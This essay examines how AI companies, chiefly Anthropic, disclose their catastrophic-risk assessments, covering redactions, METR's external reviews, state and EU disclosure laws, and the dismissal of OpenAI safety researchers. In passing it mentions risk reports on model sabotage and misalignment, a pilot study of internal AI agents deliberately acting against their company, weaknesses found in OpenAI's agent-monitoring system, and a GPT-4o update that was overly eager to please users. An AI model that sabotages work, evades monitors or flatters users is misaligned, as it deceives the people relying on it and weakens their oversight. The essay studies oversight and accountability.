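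A fairer test would include every study that a company's researchers proposed in the years before and after a leak, whether or not it now seems important. Independent readers could rate how embarrassing each proposal might have been, without knowing what happened to it. If approvals fell after the leak only for the embarrassing proposals, fear of exposure would explain the drop much better than a smaller budget or poor methods. The test would still leave out ideas that nobody dared to propose.

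## What AI companies disclose about their risk assessments, and to whom

Meta could decide how much of its research to publish, but companies that build the most advanced AI models have less choice. Many have promised to publish some of what they learn about their models' dangers, and laws now require some disclosure too. Anthropic made the first such promises in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

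Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out in unusual detail who sees a risk assessment and when. The policy is voluntary, and the company changes it often. Version 3.4, the fifth of 2026, took effect on 8 July and still appeared to be the latest in mid-November.

### From first draft to publication

A Risk Report covers a few catastrophic dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or sabotaging work the company trusted it to do. It describes the evidence, the precautions and the remaining risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic promises to make these reports "direct, candid, and informative" and to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous. The second promise addresses the temptation to avoid looking for evidence of danger, but outsiders would struggle to tell how much effort Anthropic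 had made.

The policy calls for an overall assessment of risk but not a probability, so a team could comply by calling a risk "low", the kind of vague statement the reputation models predict. Anthropic nevertheless says on its web page about the policy that Risk Reports "quantify risk".

Anthropic's experts carry out the assessment and write the draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with this feedback and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models.

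The report then goes to Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. Normally neither body has to approve the report, but both must if Anthropic is relying heavily on the argument that its own models add little to a danger that other companies' models already pose.

| Reader | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
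| Colleagues and some trusted outsiders | Material for comment | Before approval |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The report and the feedback available | For final approval |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, the decisions and internal feedback | Promptly after executive approval |
| At least 200 employees | The final report, unredacted | No deadline given |
| Other staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted version | No deadline given |
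| External reviewers, when Anthropic uses the policy's formal process | The report, with redactions only for legal reasons | Within a week of the board and trust |
| The public | The redacted version | Every three to six months |

Anthropic asks external reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. By that time the executives have already approved it. A reviewer who found a serious mistake could still change the outcome, but only by persuading the company to reverse a decision it had already made. Anthropic wants to work towards finishing external reviews before the board and the trust see the report, and may require this later.

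Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If something important happened the day after that date, the public might not read about it in a Risk Report for about seven months. However, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those models.

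A Risk Report counts as nearly immediate disclosure, because the company can still restrict or withdraw the models it describes. But some of the decisions it covers are older. If Anthropic started using a model internally between two reports, the next report has to explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

The timetable balances prompt publication against careful work. Until October 2024, Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The 30-day gap before publication, which the company added in July 2026, serves a similar purpose because writers no longer have to include last-minute developments.

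### What Anthropic may remove

Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to obey the law, honour contracts, protect its intellectual property, keep dangerous information from people who might misuse it, or protect someone's privacy. It may also redact for other reasons. Anthropic has committed to minimising redactions but, unlike the IMF, has no rule against cutting a passage just because it is embarrassing.

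Anthropic discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it, though it warns that many of the reasons will be very general. In February 2026, it published its first Risk Report under the current policy. The table of contents lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers don't know what it was about.

At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full risk assessment, so they can object if the public version is misleading. Before July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received an unredacted copy. Anthropic said it made the change because some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Having fewer readers may let the writers include more, but it also means fewer people can notice a misleading redaction.

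Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The company also promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These measures are more useful to someone who has already spotted a problem than to a writer deciding whether to put an awkward estimate into a draft that the chief executive will read.

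### When Anthropic must use an outside reviewer

Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", but not if it meets only one of these conditions.

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is reached if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and the speedup seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

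"Double" here means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency with which it is used each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, which the company would need to achieve in one year. Doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough.

A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, even one that does not meet the two conditions. The trust must also approve the choice of reviewers.

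On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said in its published safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, that it did not think the model had met the research threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing for its planned share sale that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the statement in the filing on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

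The statement alone does not seem to make a review compulsory. The rule applies only to a Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, and Anthropic has not publicly said that any current model has crossed the capability threshold. The last report came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027.

The policy's wording is somewhat ambiguous. Anthropic intends the threshold to define which models are highly capable, but one way of meeting it depends on the pace of progress across the whole company. Someone could reasonably argue that once the company has met the threshold, the models responsible for the faster progress should count as highly capable. A summary table in the policy also lists external review among the company's plans at this threshold, without mentioning redactions, but according to a footnote the table summarises commitments made elsewhere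 and adds no new ones. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly how it reads these passages.

Anthropic has sought outside reviews. In October 2026 it began giving a METR team access to information similar to what an employee has, and it named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

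The terms of an external review affect how much outsiders can learn from it. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers may not reveal confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the company. They must also judge whether its redactions were reasonable. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had more restrictive terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions. But if a company vetoes a review, the public may never learn that it took place.

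Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 may also have made it easier for the company to admit that it has crossed a threshold. Under the old rules, crossing one could have obliged it to adopt very expensive precautions or stop development. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic argued this gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. A chemical company whose managers shut any plant with a reported risk above 8% faces the same incentive. The new rules weaken Anthropic's incentive, but mostly by requiring less of the company when it crosses a threshold.

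### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework ties publication mainly to new model releases. Staff prepare reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and the precautions against them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide what to do. A board committee can ask for information, and the board can reverse their decision.

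OpenAI promises that when it releases a model, it will publish the scope of its tests, the results for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for going ahead. It may redact or summarise this material, for example to protect intellectual property or safety, but unlike Anthropic, it does not promise to mark each redaction. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information. At Anthropic, at least 200 people receive the full assessment without asking.

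Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches one of the company's danger levels and poses a serious risk to public safety that it has not dealt with. This warning would be private. The company also publishes documents about individual models, including a separate report in November 2025 on how it applied the framework to Gemini 3 Pro.

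Neither framework commits the company to a regular public assessment of all its models together. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that no other leading AI company explained its decisions to proceed in as structured a way as Anthropic did in its Risk Reports. They also pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### What the law requires

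California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties are for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part.

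The law has a different rule for models that a company uses only internally. The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The people who write them therefore have less reason to worry about journalists than the British officials who wrote the health service risk register, but they still have to consider how a regulator will respond.

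Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and they must keep the unredacted text for five years. In a dispute, investigators could then compare the two versions, which researchers can rarely do.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Publishing a risk estimate of 5% when the company believed the risk was 10% might break this rule. A company that never studied the risk would not have made a false statement, but it could still break the law if its published framework had promised a study. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because the law largely lets them decide how to measure danger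 and when to worry about it.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Amended to be closer to California's law, it will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. California usually allows 15 days.

In the European Union, more of the information goes to officials. Companies can use the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, which is voluntary. A signatory whose models could pose the most serious risks gives the European Commission's AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each such model. Each report includes the company's risk assessment and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

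The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. Williams and Freund consider the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what the company has to give officials under the California law and the EU code. If they are right, Anthropic has chosen to publish a redacted version of information that the law mostly requires it to give to regulators but not to the public.

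### Forecasts of future models

These rules mostly concern models that already exist, although assessing catastrophic risk always involves some judgement about what might happen. A company may also forecast how capable its models will be in a year, or when one will first be able to do something dangerous. Such forecasts matter for decisions that take a long time to carry out, such as improving security.

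Anthropic's policy does not list forecasts among the required contents of a Risk Report. The company must describe its plans for monitoring risks and discuss any other considerations material to its analysis, which could include a forecast. The 2024 version came closer to requiring forecasts, because assessments had to include informal estimates of how further research and larger models would affect capabilities.

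A forecast can still determine whether Anthropic has met its research threshold, because the company counts an expected doubling of progress as well as an observed one. Its November statement relied on this rule. Zinner points out that, in the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models, say how much faster it expected progress to become, or give a date.

Outside evaluators have seen some of the unpublished evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists forecasts of measurements for future models among the material that METR could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. The public therefore knows that the forecasts exist and that an outside evaluator has read them, but not what they predict.

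In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it would have time to prepare. In 2025 it committed to publishing test results, precautions and its reasons for releasing a model, but not forecasts. California's law does not specifically require forecasts of future capabilities either.

The EU code requires a signatory's framework to estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate goes to the AI Office, but the company does not necessarily have to include it in the public summary. For example, a company could tell the AI Office that it saw a 50% chance of reaching the next risk level within 18 months, and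 publish a summary that gave no date.

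## What has been observed at AI companies so far

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea behind policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. When the company adopted the new version in February 2026, he published a personal account of what had been wrong with the old one, including how it had affected risk assessments.

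### Pressure to find that models were safe

Under the old policy, Anthropic had to meet much stricter standards once its models crossed certain thresholds, such as those for helping to make weapons or automating AI research. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross such thresholds within two years. Staff generally took the stricter standards to include protecting the models from theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic.

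The people assessing the models therefore knew that an alarming result could harm the company. Karnofsky said he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that precautions would be strong enough in time, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

The evidence was often too weak to show whether a risk was high or low. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that a particular risk was low. More than nine months later, after a lot of work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. With evidence like that, an assessor could defend either conclusion.

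Publication seems to have had a better effect. When Anthropic introduced the stronger protections, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed the protections met its standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that collecting the information in one place showed the company its biggest weaknesses. Later, when someone suggested exempting a customer from the safety filters or changing the filters, colleagues would often point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update.

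The pressure Karnofsky described came mainly from the threat of a pause, so staff would probably have felt it even if the company had kept its assessments private. A confidential report might also have brought some of the benefit he attributed to the published one, since the board would have read it too. The reluctance to weaken precautions probably depends more on publication, because the company would have to defend the change publicly.

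In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause but kept publishing risk assessments. Comparing its findings before and after that date could therefore show the effect of the automatic consequences, but not of publication. Since then, the company has raised its estimate of one catastrophic risk and said that it has met its threshold for accelerated research. Both statements fit Karnofsky's prediction that honesty would be easier under the new rules. But Anthropic's models also became much more capable over those months, so its findings would probably have become more alarming anyway.

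Karnofsky's account is good evidence that people at Anthropic felt pressure to reach reassuring conclusions. He had a reason to emphasise the pressure, since he had pushed for the new policy for about a year and the pressure was one of his arguments for it, but it was also awkward for an employee to admit about his own company. His account is much weaker evidence that people resisted the pressure, because someone who had given in without noticing would probably also say they had resisted.

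### What reviewers found in the first reports

Outside reviewers soon found problems in Anthropic's published assessments. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed both an unredacted copy of the version dated 11 February and a revised version it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revised version in content, though not necessarily word for word.

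Two months later, METR (2026) published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material as well as Anthropic's February report itself. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research in any field was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. It reached the same conclusion in an updated review meant to account for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

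The review shows that expecting outside readers did not lead the writers to make a convincing case the first time. It does not show that the risk was higher than Anthropic thought, because a poor argument can still have a correct conclusion. The discipline effect seems to have worked partly through later correction, which came about three months after the report. That correction is useful for the next report, but less so for decisions the company had already made based on the first one.

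Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, contained a lot of bad news. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had an unreleased internal model it did not plan to sell, and that filters meant to block dangerous requests about biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months.

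A company that wanted only to look safe would probably not have published that last item. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was at first sceptical about these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he concluded that Anthropic was revealing much more than it had to. His favourable view assumed that the company was not silently leaving out the worst of it.

The August report is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the chilling effect, in which a company that must publish its findings stops recording anything embarrassing. It is less informative about milder versions. A company may disclose a failure it has already fixed, since this makes it look honest and does it little harm, and still be guarded about a danger that is getting worse.

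### Just under a factor of 2

One sentence in the August report allows a rare comparison of a public assessment with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, which METR had read.

According to Brinsa, the private version gave Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup as just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that describing the result as roughly 2 would have been more informative than describing it as less than 2.

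The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the speed of AI progress. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic's best estimate of the speedup was 1.97 and its uncertainty followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true speedup exceeded 2 would then be about 46%. If the company thought 1.97 was probably too high and lowered its best estimate to 1.85, the chance would still be about 31%. Few people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would guess that the odds were that high. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), written on the day the report came out, simply said that Anthropic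 did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

This looks more like editing for release than a change of judgement. If Anthropic's staff had convinced themselves of a lower figure because the public would see it, the private version should have been just as reassuring. Instead, they wrote down their doubts in it, and colleagues with access to the full report could read them. The company's own decisions were not necessarily worse as a result, but outsiders did not get the warning. In the reputation models' terms, the public learned whether Anthropic's estimate was above or below 2, but not how close it was to 2.

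The private version contained one qualification that made the speedup sound smaller and another that made it sound larger, and the public sentence included neither. Somebody summarising a technical passage could easily have dropped both without meaning to mislead. But leaving out the second mattered more, because a true speedup of 2.1 would mean Anthropic had crossed its threshold, while 1.7 would mean it was still below, as readers already believed.

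Commercial secrecy is a weak explanation for the omission. Anthropic had already told competitors that the speedup was significant but less than 2, and adding that it might be slightly more than 2 would hardly have helped them build better models. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review in November, but the private wording still became public. This suggests the company did not consider it very sensitive, at least by then.

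Still, this is only one sentence in a 186-page document, and people noticed it because the two versions differed. It can't show how often Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private wording, or whether the expectation of publication had already made the private version more cautious.

Anthropic later moved from giving a minimum speedup to declaring that it had met the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the company had put the speedup at 1.5 or more in a document accompanying its Opus 5.5 model about six weeks earlier. That statement would be true whether the speedup was 1.5 or 2.5, so it committed the company to very little. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*), and on 10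 November it declared that it had.

These statements don't necessarily contradict one another, because if the speedup was just below 2 in July, a small increase would have been enough to change the answer by November. A company can also have opposite incentives when it writes for investors and when it writes a safety report on the same subject. If it plays down a risk when selling shares, it may have to compensate buyers later, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer the more alarming wording.

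### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

While the August report was circulating, METR was at Anthropic trying to measure the acceleration for itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. The data covered computing power, staff numbers, the use of AI at the company, and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models.

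METR also saw Anthropic's unpublished forecasts of how a future model would perform. If the researchers made these forecasts for their own planning, before they knew METR would read them, the forecasts would be a good record of what the researchers really expected. They would also be much easier to check than an estimate of catastrophic risk, because the model's results would show within months whether they were accurate.

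METR had considerable access. Brinsa reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. According to Brinsa, METR had not asked to try the models.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence comes largely from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score.

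| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The overall judgement also rested on evidence that METR could not publish. METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

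These redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it all together. METR's team was not unanimous, and another team with the same access might reasonably have reached a different conclusion. Readers are therefore relying on the team's judgement as well as its honesty in describing the evidence.

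METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is especially hard to check. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted assessment, says Anthropic redacted the reasons for believing AI was the main cause. Cotra still concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Despite the redactions, the main finding reached outsiders and changed their minds, but they had to take much of it on trust.

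The assessment also shows how far the public evidence lagged behind the private evidence. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. The scores of unreleased models made that much harder to believe. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it does not seem to have formed its conclusion in advance.

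Some of the private evidence was also quite poor, even if it was candid. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, which colleagues can normally see, so later voters could have copied earlier ones. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

### Who reviews the reviewer?

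External reviewers also have their reputations and future prospects to consider. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it received free use of the company's models, mainly for analysing data. One member of METR's team discussed a job at Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Anthropic said in October, when describing its approach to outside evaluation, that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

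However, METR depends on companies for access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A reviewer in this position might be tempted to call a redaction "understandable" while privately thinking the company was hiding something. METR still complained that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, but we can't tell from the published text whether it softened the complaint.

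As part of the project, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have feared the answer, or the check may have been too much work or revealed too much about its business. Outsiders know that Anthropic stopped the check only because METR was able to disclose it. If an internal team had been doing the work, they would probably never have learned of the plan.

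Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a different section of the August Risk Report. Their task was narrower, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version, without the wider access that METR's other team had. Anthropic suggested changes after seeing a draft of the review, and the reviewers adjusted some wording and improved part of their method. They said that none of their conclusions changed. That is reassuring about the final edits, but reviewers who have seen only a company's report can't discover much that it leaves out.

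### A request from Parliament

On 27 November 2026, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied by letter a week later. White (2026) said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and had removed confidential information that was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White said the company therefore could not give the committee the unredacted assessment or the missing information.

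White acknowledged that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, had written on X a month earlier that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but had conceded that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

These statements are good evidence of Anthropic's official position. They are also some evidence that METR's estimate was close to what senior people at the company believed, although the statements were public and came after METR had published. If McCandlish had privately thought the true figure was 3, he would have had little reason to correct METR on X.

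The correspondence also shows that an outside evaluator had read the evidence, under an agreement that allowed Anthropic to redact the evaluator's findings, while elected politicians received only the public version. White's explanation is a more convincing reason to keep the details from rival companies than from a parliamentary committee, unless Anthropic feared that the committee would publish them or fail to keep them secure.

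We can't tell from this whether the redactions affected what Anthropic's researchers wrote for their colleagues. The right to redact may even have made them more willing to show METR sensitive material, just as the IMF's deletion rules let its staff be franker with the Board. In both cases, readers of the public version get less information.

### Four companies in one pilot

METR had tried a different arrangement earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside a company might deliberately act against it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. The companies let METR test internal models, read those models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence, according to METR's summary as reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

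METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR could use publicly. Because METR wrote down its findings before negotiating what to release, a company's managers could learn about a weakness even if the public never did. METR also stated that, apart from redactions disclosed in the public report, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

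That statement is more informative than silence, because METR would damage its reputation if it turned out to be false. But it covers only information that companies removed, not criticism that METR might have softened. The companies took part voluntarily, and METR presumably wanted them to do so again. A company that disliked its private report could approve as little evidence as possible or decline to join the next study.

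An independent reader could look for softening by comparing each private report with the corresponding parts of the public report, as IMF staff did with their country papers, and counting how often a specific weakness became a general one. The comparison would miss any restraint in the private reports themselves, which METR wrote knowing that each company would read its own report before deciding what the public could see.

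The four companies may also be unusual, because a company that expected an embarrassing result had good reason to stay out. We therefore cannot infer how other companies would behave from the participants' willingness to open their systems. Joining the pilot also does not guarantee that a company's employees feel free to speak to evaluators, as a dispute at OpenAI later that year showed.

### Dismissals and departures at OpenAI

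On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

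Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a genuine rule about confidential information while trying to tell an evaluator something important. It would help to know how OpenAI treated people who shared similar information with outsiders for other reasons. OpenAI's explanation would look stronger if it had dismissed them too, while the researchers' account would be more believable if it had only given them a warning.

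The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI was right about the rules. Employees who see three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about contact with METR may answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. The evaluator would then receive less information, and there would be nothing to redact. The three researchers feared this effect, but no one has measured it yet. They also had an obvious interest in presenting their dismissals as a threat to safety research.

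OpenAI has sometimes allowed evaluators to publish unwelcome findings. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, as it existed on or before 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the systems it was using, though METR had not verified this. However, a company can tolerate criticism it has authorised and still punish employees who contact outsiders without permission.

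In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI might harm the economy. One of its economists, Tom Cunningham, had left in September. In a parting message, he reportedly told colleagues that their team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI said it had hired its first chief economist the year before and had since broadened its economic research.

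Cunningham's departure is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint, because leaving meant giving up a well-paid job. It shows that one economist found the conditions unacceptable, but not that OpenAI suppressed a particular result. An expanded research programme could still leave out the most awkward questions, as Meta's critics said of its work on children's safety. Kwon's message could mean that he wanted researchers to do more about the problems they found, or that he wanted them to publish less about problems the company could not solve.

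## Arguments over when and to whom confidential assessments should be released

On 4 December 2026, White refused to give a House of Commons committee METR's unredacted assessment of Anthropic. The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), accepting that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but asking for the full text in confidence by 11 December. An organisation can decide separately who may read an assessment and when, so Anthropic could show this one to the committee now and to the public in five years.

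### Publishing while decisions are still open

People who read an assessment early can still act on it. If a chemical plant's neighbours learn this year that it has a 10% chance of a serious accident, they can press for repairs or plan an evacuation, but in five years it may be too late for either.

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* applies this argument to AI companies. If a company discovers that its model can explain new ways to make biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately so that they can prepare defences. The article argues that companies should share forecasts and projections of risk as well as test results. Google had done a little of this by warning that its Gemini models might become dangerously good at cyberattacks within the "next few months".

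One reader replied that everyone wants early warning without leaks to rivals or hostile states, but that this is hard to achieve. The reader also asked whether governments could require disclosure without leading people to hide their models.

Early readers can also catch mistakes. The article suggests that outside experts might have spotted the flaw in OpenAI's testing that let through an update making GPT-4o too eager to please its users. That example is better evidence for letting outsiders test models than for publishing internal forecasts. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February Risk Report is more relevant, because METR found a weak argument by reading the assessment itself.

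Full publication also makes selective quotation easier to detect. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after some security incidents and reported three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered questions about which models, dates and kinds of test those runs covered, or whether there had been other incidents. With the full data, readers could check how many of the runs gave a model any opportunity to cause such an incident. If only 1% did, the rate among those runs was about one in 470.

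Publication doesn't stop other people from quoting selectively, though, as the debate over the 2007 Iran estimate showed.

### Opening up the research itself

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed much more radical openness. Its Plan A is an agreement between the United States and China to regulate advanced AI together, and depends on "total research transparency". Roughly, this means anyone could see whatever a company's AI researchers can see, including training code and designs, and run the same experiments. The trained models, customers' data and a few other sensitive items would stay secret.

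A post on Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Cotra writes, explains why this appeals to someone who had just run METR's pilot study of four AI companies. METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk it was studying, so it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared the exercise to checking a building's security by asking about unlocked doors instead of asking for the blueprints. The companies' lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers. During the months that METR and the companies spent on redactions, only a small group at METR could discuss all the material. When more people saw it, they raised many new points.

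Total research transparency might damage candour less than publishing memos would, because it would mostly reveal facts. An engineer can't soften the results of a training run the way they can soften a sentence about risk. If a company avoided an experiment because the result might embarrass it, an outsider could also run the experiment instead.

However, the plan would destroy much of the value of the companies' trade secrets and give up much of the United States' lead over China. The AI Futures Project guesses, very roughly, that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects, compared with 14% under the tightest security it considered. It accepts these losses because it worries more about governments regulating AI badly for lack of good information. It also expects companies to race less if they cannot keep their discoveries secret.

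That benefit depends on everyone taking part. A single company that published its methods would help its rivals without giving them a reason to slow down.

### Documents the company did not offer

Governments can also demand documents. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI while investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

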